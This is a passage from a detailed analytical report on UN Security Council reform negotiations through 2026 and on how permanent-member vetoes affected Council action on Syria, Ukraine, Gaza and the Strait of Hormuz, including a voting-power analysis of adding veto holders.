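After Addis Ababa, Wang advised the Group of Four to withdraw its draft because it would certainly lose (*China asks G4 to withdraw UN reform proposal*). The Group did not call a vote. A defeat would have shown publicly that its members lacked the support they claimed. The African Union could not expect votes from states that opposed new vetoes, and Uniting for Consensus had said from the start that it did not want a vote, even on its own text. In November Bolton told the Assembly, "we bit off more than we could chew" (Reuters' *US Seeks Fresh Start on Security Council Reform*).

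### Permanent members or rival claimants

Neither the 1997 plan nor the 2005 plan reached ratification, so no permanent member had to refuse it. The states that stopped them in the Assembly were mostly the candidates' neighbours and competitors. *UN Reform Bogged in Complex Political Geometry* (Banya, 2005) lists the pairs: Pakistan against India, Argentina and Mexico against Brazil, South Korea and China against Japan, and Italy against Germany. Resolution 53/30 is the clearest evidence for this explanation, because middle-sized states wrote the draft that led to it, while the United States, Britain and France sponsored the opposing amendments.

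The article *Africa's Quest for Reform of the United Nations Security Council* likewise argues that impractical demands have held back a legitimate African claim. Bankole Adeoye, an African Union commissioner, disagrees. His *Keynote Address on the United Nations Security Council Reform* says that reform has stalled "because power is entrenched", since each permanent member can refuse to ratify. As an African Union official, he has reason to place the blame outside the Union, and the amendment rule did not oblige the Addis Ababa summit to reject the London terms.

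But the rule did influence what the claimants quarrelled about. The Namibian's *Deadlock over UN Council reforms* observed that the African demand looked impractical largely because the five would not share the veto. The Group of Four postponed the veto question partly so that the five might ratify its plan, but the African Union could not accept the postponement. Another reason for postponing was that offering Africa vetoes would have lost the Group votes elsewhere, since Sweden, Switzerland, New Zealand and others also opposed new ones.

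Even if the summit had accepted the London terms, success would have been unlikely. Indian officials expected at least 40 African votes, which they said would bring them closer to the 128 they needed. Germany's ambassador hoped that the permanent members would give way after losing in the Assembly, as they had after the 1963 vote. But they gave up almost nothing by ratifying in 1965. This time China would have had to accept Japan as a permanent member, and the United States would have had to accept a Council at least five seats larger than it wanted. Rival claimants prevented any draft from coming to a vote in 2005, but if the Assembly had adopted one, China or the United States would probably not have ratified the amendment.

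## Negotiations since 2009 and the proposals of 2026

### How the negotiations work

After the 2005 drafts failed, the General Assembly moved the question of enlarging the Council to a new forum, the Intergovernmental Negotiations. It set them up by consensus in September 2008, in decision 62/557, and they have continued in yearly rounds since February 2009. Under the decision, delegates are to seek a solution with the "widest possible political acceptance". The decision divides the subject into five "clusters": categories of membership, the veto, regional representation, the Council's size and working methods, and its relationship with the Assembly.

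Each year the Assembly's president appoints two co-chairs. In the 2025–26 round they were the ambassadors of Kuwait and the Netherlands, Tareq AlBanai and Lise Gregoire-van Haaren. At their first meeting, on 21 January 2026, each state could speak for three minutes and each group of states for five (United Nations' *General Assembly* (2026)). The meetings are informal, so delegates don't vote. At the end of the round the co-chairs write a paper on "convergences and divergences", which gives their own reading of the talks and isn't binding. The Assembly then carries the negotiations over to its next session.

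It did so most recently on 28 July 2026, without a vote. Several delegations that had just agreed to the decision then listed their objections to the co-chairs' paper, according to the meeting transcript (United Nations' *General Assembly* (2026)). India's delegate compared the talks' 17 cycles to a soul passing through births and deaths, with "no liberation in sight".

After all these rounds, delegates still have no negotiating text, meaning a draft amendment they could revise line by line. The closest document is a collection of national positions from July 2015. Since the 2022–23 session, groups have also presented "models", outlines of the Council they want.

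In a September 2024 declaration called the Pact for the Future, world leaders promised to correct a "historical injustice" against Africa as a priority and to improve the representation of Asia-Pacific, Latin America and the Caribbean. They also asked the negotiators to develop a "consolidated model", a single outline based on the rival ones. But the Pact did not mention adding permanent seats, so governments that disagreed on that question could all accept it. The July 2026 decision still refers to developing a consolidated model "in the future".

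### The dispute over consensus

On 26 October 2026, during an Assembly debate on the use of the veto, India's ambassador, P. Harish, said that the demand for consensus had become a "disguised, de facto veto" in the negotiations. He argued that decision 62/557 calls for wide acceptance, not consensus. IANS's *India decries 'disguised, de facto veto' preventing UNSC reform advancing* (2026) reports that he compared this demand to the Council's unwritten rule that presidential statements, press statements and sanctions committee decisions need consensus. Under that rule, any of the fifteen members can block one, often without giving a reason.

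Harish's main target was Uniting for Consensus, the group led by Italy that opposes new permanent seats. It has twelve members, and Samvada World's *UN Security Council Reform* (2026) lists China and Indonesia as observers. The group replies that agreement has to come before a text. Italy's ambassador told the January meeting that a consolidated model or a text would be "premature" until positions had converged. Pakistan's ambassador said in July, "It is convergence that must lead to consolidation", and added that some of those who complained about slow progress had not changed their own positions for decades. South Korea, another member, warned that starting from a single text could narrow the room for agreement. The group also insists that the five clusters form a package, no part of which is agreed until the whole is agreed.

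India's reading of the rules is better than Pakistan's. Pakistan's ambassador told the January meeting that the widest possible agreement means consensus, citing decision 62/557 and resolution 53/30, but resolution 53/30 requires the votes of only two thirds of the members. France, which wants a text, called the search for absolute consensus hopeless and pointed out that the Charter does not require it for an amendment. A text also need not record an agreement, since UN negotiators often start from drafts full of disputed passages.

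The custom of consensus is only part of the explanation. The Group of Four counted 119 states that had spoken in favour of both new permanent and new elected seats during the 2025–26 session. That is a clear majority of the UN's 193 members, but ten short of the 129 needed to adopt an amendment. The 119 support the principle but do not agree on who should get the seats or whether the new members should have a veto. Any 65 states can block an amendment by withholding their votes, so the 74 states outside the Group of Four's count could block new permanent seats, and the 119 could block a plan that had none.

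China, Russia, the United States, Egypt and Algeria also oppose moving to a text now, as Uniting for Consensus does. Egypt and Algeria want permanent African seats with a veto, but they say that a text should come only after wide agreement on all five clusters.

The Group of Four submitted a draft directly to the Assembly in 2005, and nothing in the Charter prevents it from doing so again, so delegates argue over whether the Intergovernmental Negotiations are the "exclusive" forum for reform, as the co-chairs' paper describes them. China, Russia and Pakistan say they are. The Group of Four and L.69, a group of 42 developing countries that includes India, reply that no Assembly decision has made them the exclusive forum.

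### The rival proposals

| | Total seats | New permanent seats | Elected seats | Veto for new members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group of Four | 25 or 26 | 6 | 4 or 5 more | Not used before a decision at a 15-year review |
| African Model | At least 26 | At least 2 for Africa | 5 for Africa, instead of 3 | Yes, as long as the veto exists |
| Uniting for Consensus | Up to 27 | None | Up to 12 more, some with longer terms | No |
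| Co-chairs' "fixed regional seats" | About 22 | None for named states | 6 or 7 regional seats with renewable terms | Yes |

The first three proposals have changed little since 2005. The Group of Four proposes six new permanent seats, with two for Africa, two for Asia-Pacific, one for Latin America and the Caribbean, and one for Western Europe and others. L.69 proposes a similar Council of 27 seats, with six new permanent members and an elected seat reserved for small island states.

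According to LatestLY, Brazil's delegate, Norberto Moretti, presented the Group of Four's position on the veto in April 2026. New permanent members would not use the veto until governments had settled the question at a review after fifteen years. Moretti offered this as a sign of flexibility. The proposal leaves open what would happen if the review reached no decision. If the new members needed a second Charter amendment to obtain the veto, any of the present five could block it by refusing to ratify it. If they already had the veto in law and had only promised not to use it, a no vote from one of them would still count as a veto.

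India accepts the delay but also says that, as long as the veto exists, every permanent member must have it. On 20 April its delegate called for an "all or none principle" (Embassy of India, Kathmandu's *India's Statement in the IGN meeting on Security Council reforms* (2026)). These positions are consistent only if the delay is temporary. For at least fifteen years, India would be a permanent member without a usable veto, a status it calls second class.

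African heads of government endorsed the African Model in February 2026, and Sierra Leone presented it to other negotiators in April. The model repeats the African demands of 2005 for at least two permanent seats with full rights, five elected seats and the African Union's right to choose the candidates. In a February meeting on categories of membership (United Nations' *General Assembly*), Sierra Leone's ambassador said that renewable seats could not replace permanent ones. He was willing to discuss a periodic review of the whole reform, but not one that could reopen Africa's claim to the veto.

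In the April debate (United Nations' *The African Union Committee of Ten Heads of State and Government*), Kenya repeated the old African argument that asking for the veto does not mean approving of it. India and many others welcomed the African model, which the co-chairs had been waiting for before trying to combine the other models. It did not settle the old disagreement with the Group of Four over when new members could start using the veto.

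Uniting for Consensus would add only elected seats. Some would have terms of three to five years, and their holders could seek immediate re-election, which today's elected members cannot do. The group's main argument is that elected members are more accountable, because a permanent member represents only itself and never has to stand for election again, while a state that wants another term must keep the Assembly's support. The group also points out that 59 countries have never sat on the Council, and that power has shifted over the past twenty years and will shift again. South Korea said that new entrenched privileges would make the Council less adaptable.

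That last argument is strong against naming new permanent members in the Charter, because removing them later would be as hard as removing the present five. It is weaker against long terms. Liechtenstein, which belongs to neither camp, suggests seats of eight to ten years with no veto and no limit on re-election, so a state could stay on the Council for as long as the Assembly kept re-electing it.

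Pakistan goes further on the veto and wants to abolish it or "severely restrict" its use. Its ambassador, Asim Iftikhar Ahmad, argued in April that more elected members would "tilt the balance away from the permanent members", because a veto against a larger majority would be more isolated and harder to justify (The Express Tribune's *Pakistan calls for abolition of veto power, opposes permanent membership expansion* (2026)). One veto would still defeat a proposal with 26 votes in favour, just as it defeats one with 14, so the effect would be political. Mexico, which belongs to the same group, considers abolition unrealistic for now and prefers limits on vetoes in cases of mass atrocities.

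Harish objected in June that adding only elected seats would leave the power of the five permanent members unchanged (News On AIR's *India cautions UNSC reforms fail if expansion limited to only non-permanent category* (2026)). The voting figures from 1965 support him, because the five lost almost no power when the Council grew. But the Group of Four's plan would also leave their power unchanged for as long as the new members cannot use a veto.

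### What more vetoes would cost

Adding vetoes reduces the number of ways a proposal can pass. In a Council of 25 that needs 14 votes, as in the Group of Four's 2005 draft, members voting yes or no can produce 2^25, or 33,554,432, patterns. If only the present five have a veto, a proposal needs all five and at least nine of the other twenty, and 784,626 patterns pass. If six new permanent members also have a veto, a proposal needs all eleven and at least three of the other fourteen, and 16,278 patterns pass. The middle row of the table shows the result if two new members have a veto, as they would in an enlargement that created permanent seats only for Africa.

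| Members with a veto | Patterns that pass | Shapley–Shubik index of each veto holder | Index of each other member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.34% | 19.5% | 0.12% |
| 7 | 0.69% | 14.2% | 0.02% |
| 11 | 0.049% | 9.1% | 0.0001% |

Increasing the number of veto holders from five to eleven cuts the share of voting patterns that pass a resolution by a factor of about 48. Lowering the required majority could not make up for this, because more than 99% of the patterns in which all eleven veto holders vote yes already pass.

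The index helps explain why new vetoes have opponents among both the five permanent members and the members without a veto. Each of the five would lose more than half of its voting power if six more permanent members gained a veto. The members without a veto would lose nearly all of theirs, because a proposal supported by all eleven permanent members would need only three votes from the other fourteen members.

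Like the earlier figures, these treat every vote as a coin toss and leave out abstentions, so they do not predict how many resolutions a larger Council would adopt. Suppose instead that each of the six new veto holders would independently block 2% of the drafts that could otherwise pass. The Council would then lose about 11% of them (1 − 0.98⁶). If each blocked 10%, the loss would be 47%. If the new members objected only to drafts that China, Russia or the United States would have vetoed anyway, the Council would lose none.

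The calculation does show that, with the same size and majority, an extra veto can never make a proposal easier to pass. An extra veto also gives one more government the chance to weaken a draft in private. Moretti answers that new permanent members would change how the Council behaves and make it more democratic, a claim that no count of voting patterns can test. Moretti also argues that worries about paralysis should not become a "pretext" for keeping the Council's present membership.

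### The co-chairs' proposal and the paper of June 2026

The co-chairs sought their own compromise. AlBanai (2026), in *Recent developments and current state of the Inter-Governmental Negotiation (IGN)*, described "fixed regional seats" to a meeting in Addis Ababa in March. The Council would gain six or seven new seats in total, with a fixed number for each region. The Assembly would elect states to these seats for long terms, and each state could be re-elected up to twice. While in office, these states would have all the privileges of the current permanent members, including the veto. A review clause would let governments adjust the system later.

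The Charter gives the veto only to permanent members. Under this plan, a state could have a veto without holding it forever, and the Assembly could replace a veto holder at an election without amending the Charter. But the plan would create eleven or twelve vetoes on a Council of about 22. With eleven veto holders, at most one in 2,048 possible combinations of yes and no votes would pass a resolution, whatever majority the Council required. With twelve, it would be at most one in 4,096.

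Most of the large groups disliked the proposed third category of membership. The Group of Four said the seats were elected seats under another name and that no state had proposed them. An Indian delegate said nobody could grant a veto without knowing which country would use it (New India Abroad's *India rejects proposal for third category of UNSC membership*). African governments had already ruled out renewable seats as a substitute for permanent ones. Pakistan welcomed the effort to find a compromise but could not accept seats held "in perpetuity" with the privileges of the five current permanent members. China was more positive and called the concept innovative.

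The co-chairs nevertheless included the idea in their paper of 10 June 2026, which they revised and recirculated on 1 July. The two camps are most divided over whether a holder could be re-elected indefinitely or only a limited number of times. According to Nigeria, the revised wording would let states decide that.

The paper drew other complaints, several of them about single words. It described the delegations supporting new permanent seats as a "significant" number, but the Group of Four, L.69 and Nigeria wanted "majority". It treated the meaning of permanent membership as still open, although India thinks Article 23 settles it. Russia objected that the paper listed Eastern Europe's need for better representation as a point on which everybody agreed. Delegates contest these details because the paper is their closest thing to a shared record and the next round will start from it.

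### Where the five permanent members stand

The United States told the January meeting that it was open to "modest reform" that did not make the Council less effective. It opposes "any alteration or expansion of the veto", including voluntary limits on its use. Its delegate objected to the idea that the General Assembly should comment on vetoes. She added that Council members must be able to carry the role's burdens, including financial ones, and that no proposal was ready for the amendment process. The Trump administration's statement endorsed no new permanent seat. Under President Biden, the American ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, had supported two permanent seats for Africa and an elected seat for small island states (MyJoyOnline).

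China says reform should give developing countries more say and correct the injustice to Africa first, but it does not endorse new permanent seats as the way to do this. In January its ambassador spoke against electing a state once "for an indefinite life term" and favoured seats that rotate within regions or groups. He also said Japan was not qualified for permanent membership, citing its wartime record and its current military policy.

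Russia wants a Council with membership in the "low 20s" and more members from Africa, Asia and Latin America. It opposes any new seat for Western or Eastern Europe, which would exclude Germany. Its delegate said that states from those regions tend to vote as a bloc and add nothing to the Council's work. Like China and the United States, Russia thinks it is too early for a text.

Britain and France support adding both permanent and non-permanent seats and want the negotiators to move towards a text. In January, Britain backed permanent seats for Brazil, Germany, India and Japan, along with permanent African representation, on a Council with a total membership in the mid-20s. France wants permanent members to restrain their use of the veto in cases of mass atrocities, and it called for specific goals that delegates could meet within the session.

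The Group of Four's plan faces objections from three governments that would have to ratify it. China opposes a permanent seat for Japan, Russia opposes another Western seat, and the United States opposes new vetoes, even delayed ones. The American position also rules out the African Model's demand for equal rights. The five permanent members have fewer objections to the elected seats that Uniting for Consensus proposes, although its total of 27 seats is more than Russia wants and probably more than Washington would call modest. The proposal's main obstacle is the General Assembly, where most states want new permanent seats as well as elected ones.

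### From September to December 2026

African leaders pressed their claim again at the Assembly's annual gathering in September, as ABC News' *A (permanent) seat at the table of power* (2026) reported. The new Assembly president, Khalilur Rahman, said Africa needed to be "at the table, not on the menu". His spokesperson said he intended to lead on reform but would follow the existing negotiations, and she declined to say whether he would try to speed them up (IANS, *UNGA president 'intends to lead' UNSC reform process*, 2026).

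China's ambassador, Fu Cong, stated Beijing's position more clearly on 22 October, at an Assembly meeting on Council reform. He opposed adopting a consolidated model in haste, starting work on a text, setting deadlines, or carrying out the reform in steps, and he rejected any alternative forum (People's Daily's *UN Security Council reform should address over-representation of developed countries* (2026)). Harish's complaint about disguised vetoes came four days later.

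*Масса вето* ("A Mass of Vetoes"), an article in the Russian newspaper Izvestia (Sevriuk and Kostina, 2026), was more hopeful. It said at the end of September that reform would be on the agenda of December meetings and that the first agreements were expected by the end of the year. The October statements make an agreement on permanent seats or the veto by then very unlikely.

Some campaigners want to bypass the negotiations by calling a conference to review the whole Charter under Article 109. The Article 109 Coalition, a group of civil-society organisations, is working for one, and Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, said in September 2024 that his government was considering a proposal. The conference could adopt recommendations by a two-thirds vote, so supporters of reform would not be bound by the custom of consensus. But they would first need 129 votes in the Assembly to call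 it, and any permanent member could still block the resulting amendment by not ratifying it.

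## Syria, Ukraine, Gaza and the Strait of Hormuz: what vetoes stopped

### The record since 1946

By the start of December 2026 the permanent members had cast at least 323 vetoes. The standard table, *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (Sievers and Daws, 2026), lists 320 up to 7 April 2026, and two later votes added three. On 17 September Russia and China vetoed an American draft on monitoring sanctions against Iran (Euronews, *Russia, China block US push to maintain UN oversight of Iran sanctions*, 2026). On 30 October Russia vetoed an American draft on Western Sahara (Lederer, *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated*, 2026).

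| Permanent member | All vetoes | On UN membership | Since 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, including the Soviet Union | 158 | 51 | 44 |
| United States | 94 | 7 | 27 |
| United Kingdom | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| China | 23 | 2 | 20 |
| France | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Other counts are higher. In August 2026, before the last two votes, the Council on Foreign Relations counted 162 Russian vetoes and 95 American ones. Sievers and Daws leave out two vetoes cast in private meetings on the choice of a Secretary-General, because the official records do not name the states that cast them. The Soviet Union and the United States later acknowledged one each. Adding these explains the American figure but leaves a gap of five for Russia. The Council on Foreign Relations does not explain its method, but the gap may come from the early membership votes, when the Security Council often considered several applicants at once.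 Security Council Report counts only 37 Soviet vetoes on membership, although it takes its data from Sievers and Daws, who count 51.

The Soviet Union cast most of the early vetoes because most UN members then sided with the West. Nearly half of its 114 vetoes kept out applicants for membership. Most of those applicants joined in 1955 and 1956, after the two blocs agreed to admit each other's candidates.

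As former colonies joined the UN, the United States lost its secure majority. It cast its first veto in March 1970 and has since cast more than any other permanent member, most often to protect Israel. Britain, France and the United States together blocked ten drafts on South Africa and Namibia between 1974 and 1981. Britain and France last used the veto in December 1989, when they joined the United States in blocking a draft condemning the American invasion of Panama.

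Vetoes stopped only ten drafts in the 1990s, the fewest of any decade. They stopped 30 from 1990 to 2014, or 1.2 a year, and 37 from 2015 to 2024, or 3.7 a year. In 2024 they stopped seven, the most in a year since 1986. China has also used its veto more often, but since 2007 only alongside Russia.

### Syria

Russia vetoed 18 drafts on the Syrian civil war, which began in 2011, and China joined it on ten of them.

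| Subject | Vetoed drafts | What they would have done | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repression and political transition | 3 (2011–12) | Condemned the government's violence, backed an Arab League plan for a transition, threatened sanctions | The war spread |
| Prosecution | 1 (2014) | Referred Syria to the International Criminal Court | The court never obtained jurisdiction over Syria as a whole |
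| Truces | 3 (2016 and 2019) | Demanded a halt to attacks on Aleppo and later Idlib | The government retook all of Aleppo in December 2016 |
| Chemical weapons | 6 (2017–18) | Imposed sanctions, condemned an attack, extended or replaced the UN investigation | The investigation ended in November 2017 |
| Aid across the border | 5 (2019–23) | Renewed permission for UN convoys to enter without Syria's consent | The permission shrank and then lapsed |

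The Syria drafts vetoed in 2011 and 2012 are the best known, but they would probably not have changed the war. The draft of October 2011 condemned the repression and said that the Council would consider its options after thirty days, but it imposed no sanctions and authorised no force. Russia and China objected to where it might lead. Earlier that year they had abstained on a resolution to protect civilians in Libya, and NATO's air campaign under that resolution had helped to overthrow the government.

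The vetoes on aid had effects that are easier to trace. In 2014 the Council let UN convoys use four border crossings without the Syrian government's consent. Because this permission had an expiry date, Russia could narrow it by refusing to renew it on the old terms. The number of crossings fell to two in January 2020 and one that July. In July 2022 Russia vetoed a twelve-month renewal, and the Council settled for six months. Denmark later suggested that pressure from the elected members had helped to save that compromise. In July 2023 Russia vetoed a nine-month renewal that all ten elected members supported, and the permission lapsed. The Syrian government then agreed to let convoys use the crossing, so they continued, but the government could now stop them.

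Ending the chemical weapons investigation also had a direct effect, because the investigators had the power to identify attackers. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, a treaty body in which no state has a veto, voted in June 2018 to take over that task. It could name those responsible but not impose sanctions on them.

### Ukraine

On 25 February 2022, the day after it began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia vetoed a draft resolution that deplored its aggression and demanded that it withdraw. Eleven members voted in favour, and China, India and the United Arab Emirates abstained. On 30 September Russia vetoed another, condemning the referendums it had organised in four occupied Ukrainian regions.

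Neither draft contained sanctions or authorised force. Western governments imposed their own sanctions and sent Ukraine weapons without needing the Council's permission, and the General Assembly condemned the invasion. The February 2022 veto mainly stopped the Council from ordering a withdrawal in its own name. Russia had already ignored other legal obligations by invading, so it would probably have ignored this order too.

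On 24 February 2025, the Council voted on a short American resolution that called for a swift end to the war in Ukraine without naming Russia as the aggressor. European members proposed amendments, and Russia vetoed one that reaffirmed Ukraine's sovereignty and territorial integrity and another that called for a just and lasting peace in line with the Charter. The Council then adopted the American text as resolution 2774 by ten votes to none. France and Britain abstained, although either could have vetoed it.

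Russia could thus use its veto to keep language it disliked out of a resolution about its own war without blocking the resolution, and the war continued.

### Gaza

The war in Gaza began after Hamas and other Palestinian groups attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, killing about 1,200 people and taking about 250 hostages. By September 2025 the United States had vetoed five draft resolutions that called for a ceasefire, according to Global Issues' *Security Council*. The United States had also blocked a draft on humanitarian pauses and an application for full Palestinian membership of the UN. Russia and China vetoed two American drafts on the war, in October 2023 and March 2024.

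The United States vetoed a draft resolution on Gaza, written by the Council's ten elected members, on 18 September 2025. It demanded a permanent ceasefire, the release of all hostages and an end to Israel's restrictions on aid. The other fourteen members voted for it. The American representative, Morgan Ortagus, objected that it neither condemned Hamas nor recognised Israel's right to defend itself. By then the war had killed more than 65,000 Palestinians, according to Gaza's health authorities.

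An American-brokered ceasefire took effect about three weeks later. In November 2025 the Council endorsed President Donald Trump's plan for Gaza and authorised an international force there, with Russia and China abstaining. The vetoes had helped the United States decide when and on what terms the Council became involved in Gaza.

On 25 March 2024 the United States abstained and the Council demanded an immediate ceasefire in Gaza for the rest of Ramadan and the release of the hostages. The fighting went on and the hostages remained in captivity, which is evidence that the veto was not the only obstacle to a truce and that an earlier resolution might not have stopped the fighting either. But the American government called the resolution non-binding as soon as it passed, which probably weakened it. Israel depended on American weapons, so a demand that Washington was prepared to enforce would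 have put far more pressure on it, but abolishing the veto would not have obliged the United States to apply that pressure.

### The Strait of Hormuz

After the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, Iran retaliated against Israel and several Gulf states and disrupted shipping in the Strait of Hormuz. About a fifth of the oil the world consumes normally passes through the strait. On 11 March the Council voted 13 to none for resolution 2817, which condemned Iran's attacks on its neighbours. Bahrain, an elected member, then sought a resolution on the strait itself. Security Council Report's *Middle East Crisis* (2026) describes how Bahrain's draft changed over the next two weeks.

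Bahrain's first draft, of 21 March, invoked Chapter VII. It authorised states to use "all necessary means", the Council's usual phrase for force, in and around the strait until the Council decided otherwise. It also threatened sanctions. China and Russia objected that the draft could legitimise force without clear limits and ignored the causes of the war.

Bahrain removed the reference to Chapter VII in its third revision but kept the authorisation. The fourth revision confined the authorisation to the strait and nearby waters and added a time limit of at least six months. France, supported by Greece, still objected, and Bahrain changed the wording to "all defensive means necessary". The disagreement continued. Bahrain postponed a vote planned for 3 April and removed the authorisation altogether. The final text demanded that Iran stop its attacks on shipping, but only "strongly" encouraged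 states to coordinate defensive efforts, such as escorting merchant ships.

Bahrain had weakened the draft hoping that Russia and China would abstain, as the Associated Press reported in *Russia and China veto watered-down UN resolution aimed at reopening the Strait* (2026). Both vetoed it on 7 April, while eleven members voted in favour and Colombia and Pakistan abstained. The Russian ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, complained that the text did not mention the American and Israeli attacks "at all", according to UN News' *Security Council*. Bahrain's foreign minister replied that the failure showed the world that threats to international waterways could pass without a decisive response.

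The final text would probably have changed little. States already had the right to escort their own ships, and several American allies, including Germany, Japan and Australia, had been wary of joining an operation to reopen the strait. The text would have given an escort mission political cover and required the Secretary-General to report regularly on Iranian attacks. The original draft would have done much more by giving states a legal basis for using force in and around the strait.

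The United States and Iran reached their own arrangements. Trump extended their ceasefire indefinitely on 21 April, and it mostly held, according to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). The two countries signed an interim agreement on 17 June. The next day 25 commercial ships passed through the strait, compared with about 120 a day before the war, according to MarineLink's *Oil Shipments Through Hormuz Pick Up on Back End of Ceasefire* (2026). By early July the strait had reopened after more than 100 days of disruption (Arab News' *Strait of Hormuz reopens but UN warns poorest nations will face lasting* (2026)). Within a week, however, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Strait of Hormuz Traffic Faced a Long Road to Recovery* described the ceasefire as close to collapse.

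### Vetoes that no table records

The official record of the Hormuz draft shows one failed text and two vetoes, but not that the sponsor had already given up Chapter VII, the threat of sanctions and the authorisation of force. These concessions are an example of the pocket veto, in which the threat of a veto is enough to change a draft.

Pocket vetoes are hard to count because a draft normally becomes an official document only if its sponsors expect the Council to adopt it. A draft abandoned earlier may leave no public trace. Diplomats sometimes describe an open threat afterwards, but a permanent member may not need to make one if everybody knows its position. Security Council Report lists Rwanda, Sri Lanka and Sudan among the cases in which a threat, open or implied, prevented meaningful action against atrocities. It suggests that a think tank or university regularly interview Council members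 and record what each draft contained before it was changed or dropped.

With such a record, it would still be hard to tell whether the threat of a veto caused a change to a draft. Interfax's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council resolution on Strait of Hormuz* (2026) states that Bahrain dropped Chapter VII for fear of a Russian or Chinese veto. But France also opposed an open-ended authorisation of force, as did Greece, which has no veto. Even without vetoes, Bahrain might have had to narrow its draft to win nine votes.

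Some drafts fail without a veto because too few members support them. Immediately after Russia vetoed a draft on Western Sahara in October 2026, the Council voted on a Russian draft, which received three votes in favor, one against and eleven abstentions. Lederer notes that the United States therefore did not need to use its veto. US opposition may have influenced some of the abstentions, but tables of vetoes do not record such influence.

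The published veto totals can also exaggerate obstruction, because sponsors sometimes call a vote they know they will lose so that an opponent has to veto the text in public. Russia told the General Assembly in 2022 that many vetoes result from "a tactical struggle" of this kind. Russia had an interest in saying so, but the United States had used the same tactic in 1948, when it asked the Council to approve the atomic energy reports and expected a Soviet veto.

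### The duty to abstain

Article 27(3) of the Charter, which dates from Yalta, already requires any Council member, elected or permanent, to abstain from voting on the peaceful settlement of a dispute to which it is a party. The requirement does not cover decisions under Chapter VII.

Members followed the rule at first. The UN's record of Council practice lists eight cases of compliance between 1946 and 1951, four by India, three by Britain and one by Egypt. The legal scholar Enrico Milano, whom Security Council Report cites, found 16 failures to comply between 1952 and 1990. Argentina was the last member to invoke the rule clearly, in June 1960, when the Council considered Israel's abduction of the Nazi fugitive Adolf Eichmann from Argentine territory. Britain stayed out of a vote on Southern Rhodesia in 1980 but did not cite the rule.

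Russia's vetoes on Ukraine revived interest in Article 27(3) of the UN Charter, which requires a party to a dispute to abstain from some Council votes. When Russia vetoed a draft on the Crimean referendum in March 2014, no Council member mentioned this duty. The other permanent members may have kept quiet to protect their own votes in future disputes. After the veto of February 2022, Norway said that Russia should have abstained, and in 2024 the Pact for the Future called for full adherence to Article 27(3). Nine speakers from outside the Council, one speaking for a group of 27 states, asked for the same thing at a Council debate in November 2025, but no Council member did.

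A treaty rule can survive long disuse. Akira Kato, another legal scholar, argues that parties to a dispute must still abstain, because states have kept objecting to violations and so have not tacitly agreed to abandon the rule. It is harder to decide when the rule applies. The Charter does not define a "dispute" or a party to one, and a member can argue that the Council is dealing with a broader "situation". The Council also often does not specify which chapter of the Charter a resolution relies on. Russia could have argued that the February 2022 draft fell under Chapter VII because the draft described an act of aggression.

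Security Council Report discusses several ways to clarify the rule:

- The Council could adopt guidance, though the permanent members have little reason to help.
- The General Assembly could define the terms in a resolution, which would not bind the Council.
- The Assembly could ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion, without knowing what the judges would say.
- Sponsors could mention Chapter VI in their drafts, so that a party could not claim that the rule did not apply.

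If Russia had abstained in February 2022, the draft resolution on Ukraine would have passed with eleven votes. But the rule that parties to a dispute must abstain would not have affected most of the other vetoes in these four conflicts. The United States could say that it was not a party to the dispute between Israel and the Palestinians, and Russia and China were not parties to the fighting around the Strait of Hormuz. A strict reading might instead have disqualified the United States and Bahrain, which sponsored the Hormuz draft.

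Some governments have therefore asked for voluntary restraint. A 2015 code of conduct commits its signatories not to vote against a "credible" draft intended to prevent or end genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes. It has the support of 130 member states but only two permanent members, France and Britain. France is the only permanent member that supports a similar proposal, which it launched with Mexico. Neither France nor Britain has used its veto since 1989, so these promises have not yet been tested on a vote that mattered to them.

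### How far the veto paralyses the Council

The Council is divided, but it still adopts most of the drafts that reach a vote. It numbers its resolutions consecutively, and it adopted resolution 2774 on Ukraine in February 2025 and resolution 2817 on Iran in March 2026. It therefore passed 43 resolutions in a little over a year, while vetoes stopped two drafts, both on Gaza. During the Cold War the Council passed fewer resolutions. It had reached only number 418 by November 1977, an average of about 13 a year, or about a third of the recent rate.

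This kind of count gives every resolution equal weight, although many only renew a peacekeeping mission or a sanctions regime. It also leaves out drafts that sponsors abandoned. It still shows that vetoes don't stop the Council from working in general. The Council fails mostly in conflicts where a permanent member, or a government it protects, has a strong interest.

Even in such conflicts, a veto need not be final. Western governments blocked many drafts on Southern Rhodesia and South Africa, but the Council imposed comprehensive economic sanctions on Southern Rhodesia in 1968 and an arms embargo on South Africa in 1977. The Council sent unarmed observers to Syria in 2012, ordered the destruction of the Syrian government's chemical weapons in 2013 and authorized aid deliveries across the border in 2014. Russia accepted the chemical weapons order after negotiating its terms with the United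 States.

The voting rule cannot by itself explain the increase in vetoed drafts. The rule was the same in the 1990s, when vetoes stopped ten drafts, as in the decade from 2015, when they stopped 37. Relations among the permanent members worsened, so they made more use of a power they had always had. Without the veto, the Council would have adopted more resolutions on Syria and Ukraine, but Russia would still have had its army and its reasons for fighting.

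The harm a veto does therefore depends on what the draft would have provided. A demand for a ceasefire works only if the fighting parties obey or other states apply pressure, and states can apply pressure without the Council. But a UN mission cannot continue without a mandate. In October 2026, for example, the Council voted on two drafts on Western Sahara. The American draft would have ended the 35-year-old peacekeeping mission the following April and replaced it with a political mission. The Russian draft would have extended the peacekeeping mission for a year. Both failed, and the mandate expired the next day, which neither draft had proposed.

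Russia and China also used the veto to end UN experts' monitoring of the sanctions on Iran, but the sanctions remained in force (Associated Press, *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring*, 2026). Russia had ended expert monitoring of the North Korea sanctions in the same way in 2024. A permanent member can't repeal sanctions on its own, but it can make violations harder to detect. In the General Assembly, China defended its vote by blaming the dispute on the US withdrawal from the 2015 nuclear agreement and on two rounds of US attacks during negotiations (Global Issues, *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran*, 2026).

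The veto has clearly obstructed the Council in Syria, where it reduced access for aid convoys and ended an investigation. The case is weaker for Ukraine, because nothing in the draft resolutions would have forced Russia to leave. Gaza falls between the two. American support for a binding demand could have mattered a great deal, but the vetoes mainly reflected the absence of that support.

### The argument that the veto prevents a larger war

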